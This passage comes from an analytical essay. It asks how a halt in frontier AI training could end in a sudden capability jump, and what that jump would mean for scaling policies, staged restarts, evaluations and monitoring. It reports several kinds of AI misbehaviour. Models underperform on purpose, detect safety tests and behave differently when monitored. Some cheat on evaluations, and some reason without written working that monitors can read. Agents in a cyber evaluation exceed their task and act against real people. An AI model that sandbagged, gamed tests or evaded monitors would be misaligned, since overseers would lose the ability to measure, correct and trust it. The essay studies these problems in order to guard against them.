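Economists usually estimate b from a ratio called r, which Davidson explains is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the research equation, b is 1/r, so b = 0.5 means that each doubling of inputs doubles efficiency twice. Scale dependence inflates r along with the measured rate of progress. Davidson's invented correction, from 3.3-fold a year to 2.5-fold, would lower r by about a quarter, raising b from 0.5 to 0.65 and cutting the stored gain from 18 to 13. Whitfill and colleagues'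 figure of 0.95 for OpenAI would put b close to 1 if extra experiments translated fully into faster research.

A longer halt makes the jump larger but can also leave AI further behind the old trend. In this case, a one-year halt ends with an 11-fold jump, which brings the first new model to within two weeks of the trend. After a three-year halt, it is about nine months behind, and after a five-year halt it is 20 months behind despite a 4,100-fold jump. Most of the lasting delay comes from the later years, when researchers are running low on ideas they can find without larger training runs.

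### From effective compute to capability scores

People care about what the new model can do, which effective compute doesn't directly measure. The most convenient scale for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the statistics for a maths index that it put on a comparable scale. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty d and a steepness k. The model's chance of answering correctly is

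P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and the researchers then stretch the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. With k = 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. That rises to 73% for a model one unit better and 88% for a model two units better. Equal steps on the scale don't mean equal improvements on any particular task.

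Anthropic's version of the index gives a rough conversion from effective compute to points. METR's current trend line rises about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). METR's central estimate is that scores now rise 1.9 times as fast as before, so the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. If effective compute was growing twelvefold a year at that time, each tenfold increase added about 14 points.

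At that rate, a 27-fold jump adds about 20 points, as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 290-fold jump adds about 35 points and the 11,400-fold jump about 57. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A year earlier, the best score in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro. A 27-fold jump would therefore raise the best public score by about as much as the last year did, but the gain would come from a single model.

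The conversion from fold increases to points is very uncertain. METR's range for the acceleration is a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, which would put the earlier pace at 10 to 26 points a year. Across that range, a 27-fold jump would add 13 to 35 points.

The slope can also change when developers find a new way to train. Epoch AI found that the index was best fit by giving reasoning models a separate line, which started higher than the line for other models and rose two to three times as fast. Extrapolating from earlier models would have missed both changes. The largest jumps in the table require extrapolating far beyond any model tested so far.

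### From effective compute to loss

Pretraining loss should be easier to predict, because scaling laws relate it directly to compute. In the MIT team's experiments, a modern Transformer's loss above the floor was proportional to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute. A 27-fold increase in effective compute would reduce that part of the loss by about 26%, and a 290-fold increase would reduce it by about 41%.

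Predicting a frontier model's loss from this requires knowing the floor. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with a loss limit. Suppose OpenAI's last model before the halt had a loss of 0.76 and its scores on OpenAI's private code followed the same curve. A 27-fold jump would bring the loss to 0.64 if the floor is 0.3, to 0.69 if it is 0.5, and to 0.72 if it is 0.6. Depending on the floor, the jump could therefore go past the window of 0.68 to 0.7 where Pachocki expects new capabilities, land inside it or stop short of it. The uncertainty is even wider because the exponent comes from models of at most 29 million parameters.

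Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't tell us which abilities would appear. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open maths problems once their loss reached about 0.76. That point is easy to identify in hindsight, but Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

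### Where the conversion fails

The conversion fails most clearly for reinforcement learning. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are nearly the same. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives them as about 0.902 for o3 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, using figures from Kaplan's post. At 14 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, the 22-point gain equals a 35-fold increase, which is more than the jump in the threefold case without growing compute. OpenAI achieved this gain almost entirely through training after pretraining.

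This is a serious problem for the exchange rate, because the 15 points a year already include gains of this kind. Mowshowitz concludes from the loss data that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If Anthropic's progress was similar, each tenfold gain from pretraining alone may add fewer than 14 points, in which case the scores predicted above are too high for a jump that comes only from stored pretraining methods.

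Better pretraining could also make later training more productive. Anthropic's unreleased November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly higher than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. One model isn't enough to tell how much of the higher score came from the lower loss. Developers would also have spent the halt learning how to get more from reinforcement learning on old models. They could then apply those methods to a much better pretrained model for the first time, and nobody has data on how large the combined gain would be.

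The type of task matters too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the maths version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version. At the exchange rate above, that six-point gap equals a 2.6-fold difference in effective compute. Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, the researchers had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

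The measures that did accelerate rely heavily on maths and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. During a halt, research agents can likewise improve a training method fastest when they can score each attempt immediately. If the stored methods mostly target such tasks, a 27-fold jump could add 20 points in maths and coding but much less in work that needs a person to judge the result.

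## What the jump means for evaluating and controlling the first new models

Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a 27-fold jump in effective compute would bring, so developers would have to find out by testing the new model. Jumps of that size have happened before, as when GPT-4 took roughly 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3, even before counting better methods. But GPT-4 could do little damage if its testers missed something, while a model with 27 times the effective compute of the best 2026 systems could do much more.

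Testers learn most from questions that a model sometimes gets right. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. That product is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99, so a model that answers correctly 99% of the time needs about 25 times as many questions to be measured as well as one that answers correctly half the time. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a benchmark is informative only within a certain range of ability.

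A developer might argue that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack because it fails tests of the component tasks, or that a monitor would catch the attempt because it did so in trials with models of similar strength. After a large jump, the new model might pass those tests, and the monitor might have been tried only on much weaker models.

### A new test for every fourfold increase

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, took effect in September 2023. It required the company to retest its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests were meant to raise an alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. The October 2024 version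 kept the fourfold figure but replaced the three-month schedule with a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

If effective compute grew twelvefold a year before the halt, as in the three-year estimates, each fourfold increase took almost seven months. The first training run after the halt could go through several fourfold increases in a few weeks.

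| Jump | Fourfold steps needed | When a 90-day run would overtake the last model before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | After about 3 days |
| 420 | 5 | After about 5 hours |
| 11,400 | 7 | After about 11 minutes |

These times assume that a partly trained model is as good as a smaller model that used the same compute for its whole training. A large model is usually worse than that early in its training, so it would overtake the old model somewhat later. Testing in the middle of the run would still be a weak safeguard, because the model wouldn't yet have had the reinforcement learning that brings out many of its abilities.

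A 27-fold jump would also exceed Anthropic's sixfold margin. If the last model trained before the halt fell just short of triggering the tests, the first new model would have 4.5 times as much effective compute as the margin allows for.

The version of the policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold for the pace of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it if the company observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

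A threshold based on the pace of progress could miss a jump after a halt. A 27-fold jump equals about 1.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, which looks slow when averaged over a three-year halt, even though the whole gain arrives in one model. A limit on the size of the gain from one model to the next would catch it.

The fourfold rule could also miss capability gains if developers infer effective compute from pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan points out, doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. At the rough exchange rate for the capabilities index, a fourfold step adds about 8 points, but o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. Developers would therefore have to test again after each larger pretraining run and each major round of later training.

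### Restarting in stages

Developers could divide the jump into smaller steps by first using the new methods to reproduce a level of capability they already know. If research during the halt had made training 27 times as efficient, a run with 1/27 of the compute used for the last model before the halt should produce a model about as capable. They would then increase the compute in stages, completing each model's later training and testing it before starting the next. The table assumes that the last run before the halt took 90 days and that developers use the same chips.

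| Physical compute (last old run = 1) | Effective compute (last old run = 1) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/27 | 1 | 3 days |
| 1/9 | 3 | 10 days |
| 1/3 | 9 | 30 days |
| 1 | 27 | 90 days |

Starting with a small new model that only matches the old one helps separate the effects of new methods from the effects of greater capability. For example, new methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to follow. If the small model scores the same as the old one but its reasoning is less readable, the new methods are the likely cause. Researchers could then investigate the problem in a model no more capable than one people have used for years. They could also swap the later training between the old and new pretrained models to see which stage was responsible.

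If each run uses k times the compute of the previous one, all the earlier runs together add at most 1/(k − 1) of the final run's compute, or half for threefold steps. The earlier runs in the table add 48%.

Developers have engineering reasons to scale up gradually anyway. In gw's account of OpenAI's progress in 2026, the company probably made a few progressively larger training efforts within five or six months, some of which may have overlapped. Overlapping runs would defeat the purpose of a staged restart, because developers would decide to start the next run before seeing the results of the previous one.

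Developers would also need to decide in advance what result would make them stop. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need explicit contingency plans in case "the next training run ends up more capable than expected". Before each run, a developer could write down the range of scores it expects. If the model scored above that range, staff would not use it for research until testers understood why.

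### When small runs mislead

This plan could fail at the first stage if the stored methods' gains grow with scale. Suppose experiments were capped at 10^22 FLOP, the last old run used 10^26, and the stored methods gave a 27-fold gain in the largest experiments. The developer would then choose 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the run meant to match the old model. If the gain grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, it would be about 140-fold at that size. The new model would then have about five times the old one's effective compute, which already exceeds the fourfold interval.

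In this example, 10^24 FLOP would have been enough to match the old model. A cautious developer would start well below the predicted size and work upwards.

After that, each stage would help the developer predict the next. At the Transformer's rate, tripling physical compute raises effective compute about 4.1-fold. Once the developer had measured this, it could return to threefold steps in effective compute by enlarging each run only about 2.4-fold. If algorithmic gains grew steadily with scale, a staged restart would therefore be slower but still useful.

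Abilities that appear suddenly are a harder problem. Nobody predicted the loss at which OpenAI's models would begin to solve open maths problems, and testers might get no warning of a similar change from smaller runs. Training in stages can't show in advance the point where an ability will appear, but it limits how far past that point a model can be when testers first examine it.

### The pressure to skip stages

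Most of the delay in a staged restart comes from testing. If each round of testing takes six weeks, the three smaller runs in the table take 43 days to train and 18 weeks to test, so the developer starts its full run about 24 weeks after a competitor that skipped the stages. That delay is almost as long as the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated the United States has over Chinese companies, and longer than the usual gap between the leading American developers. More chips would shorten the training but not the part of testing that depends on human judgement.

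A company under this pressure would be tempted to shorten the tests or start the next run before the results came in. A rule that its competitors also had to follow would remove much of the temptation.

The AI Futures Project's proposals for US regulation include the option of a limit on risk, for example a maximum of about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk. Such a limit could encourage companies to make the jump in stages, because making it all in one training run would concentrate much of the danger in a short period. The limit would depend heavily on the assessors, though, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press them to judge their systems safe.

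Evaluators would have to see the new model before its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasises that companies already have internal models stronger than their public ones. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge during development. Mowshowitz lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much AI research the company's own AI performs.

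Even when evaluators have access, the public may be unable to check their conclusions, as happened when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. A company would have even more to redact after years of secret research.

### Measuring a much stronger model

Evaluators already find it hard to measure the ordinary gains from one model to the next. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

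Earlier in 2026, for example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it completed software tasks that take people that long half the time. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a test suite with few tasks left that the best models couldn't complete. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

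In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a 27-fold jump in effective compute lengthens the tasks an AI can complete about 4.5-fold. An AI that could complete 12-hour tasks would then be able to complete 54-hour tasks, which is still inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Evaluators using that test suite might not have been able to tell the two AIs apart.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Longer tasks extend the range of the test, but differences in time horizon remain hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon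 from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human completion times used to estimate models' time horizons. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. After a halt, testers would have a single new model and no recent trend, so they would have to rely on that model's horizon estimate, which is less dependable than the doubling time.

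Benchmarks can also exaggerate what a model can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal figures on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The first new model might therefore be much less useful for messy research than its scores suggested. That would be reassuring, but an error this large makes it hard to base a safety argument on the scores.

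A halt would give testers years to write longer tasks and pay people to complete them, but the testers could try those tasks only on existing models. A stronger model might find shortcuts that nobody had noticed, and then a high score would be weak evidence of its ability. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

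### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, for example by hiding its abilities. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by early 2026 AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but had not yet found evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

By December, at least one leading model often suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently when monitored, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The 96% figure means testers can't assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well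 elsewhere, but it isn't a rate of deception, because a model can suspect a test and still behave normally.

OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that the company adds monitoring during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Evidence from real use is valuable because it doesn't depend on a convincing test, but the first model after a halt would have no record of real use. A staged restart would provide some evidence from its smaller predecessors, and testers could watch whether behaviour in tests diverged from behaviour in internal use as the models grew.

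Testing a strong model can itself be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). After a halt, testers would have to secure the test environment against a model whose abilities they had not yet measured.

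### Overseeing the first new model

If tests can't show that a model is safe, developers have to rely more on watching what it does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers typically use one frontier model to review the actions and written reasoning of another. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't understand their limits well.

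Several properties that make monitoring work are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some declined "faster than we anticipated" in AISI's tests of models before release.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can solve hard problems without it. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

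A larger jump would widen the capability gap between the new model and the model monitoring it. Developers might most trust a monitor from before the halt, because people would have studied it for years. At the rough exchange rate for the capabilities index, a 27-fold jump would put the new model about 20 points ahead of that monitor, and an 11,400-fold jump would put it about 57 points ahead. Better post-training of the monitor during the halt could narrow the gap, and a monitor doesn't have to match a model in every skill to notice suspicious actions. Still, trials against weaker models would be poor evidence that the monitor could handle a gap that large.

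In a staged restart, each model that passed its tests could help oversee the next. With fourfold steps, the overseer would be only about 8 points behind. But a flaw that testers missed in one model could make it a worse judge of its successor, so a mistake at one stage would be more serious. People would need to keep older models and conventional security controls as independent checks.

Oversight also includes auditing before release and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how advances in AI could erode all of these forms of oversight. An investigation comes too late to prevent the harm an incident caused, so a large jump makes checks before release more valuable.

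### What years of safety research could add

Supporters of a halt can reply that researchers would have years to improve the tests and monitors, so it's unfair to judge the first new model against the safeguards of 2026. Researchers could also study one generation of models thoroughly instead of starting again with each release. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could eventually have to spend about 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results, which would also discourage them from using that compute for capabilities.

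AI systems could do part of this work, as OpenAI's auditing agents and AISI's cheating monitor already do. Such tools are easiest to trust when people can check them. For example, AISI estimated how many cases of cheating its monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. Nobody could run the same check for a kind of misbehaviour that had not yet appeared.

Agents have done badly on tasks where success is hard to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement.

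If this weakness lasts, agents would probably improve training methods faster than they improved safety during a halt. An agent can test a new optimiser within hours by measuring its loss, but people may have to judge whether a new evaluation would reveal deception in a model that doesn't exist yet. Rules that restricted capabilities research while reserving compute for safety would help correct the imbalance. Letting safety researchers apply the stored methods to small models below the cap would also help, although their findings might not hold for larger models.

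The value of the extra years would also depend on when the halt began. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down is most useful late, when AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. If the halt began with today's agents, people would have to do most of the judging themselves. A later halt might give them better assistants, but they would also be harder to monitor and could build up unused training methods faster.
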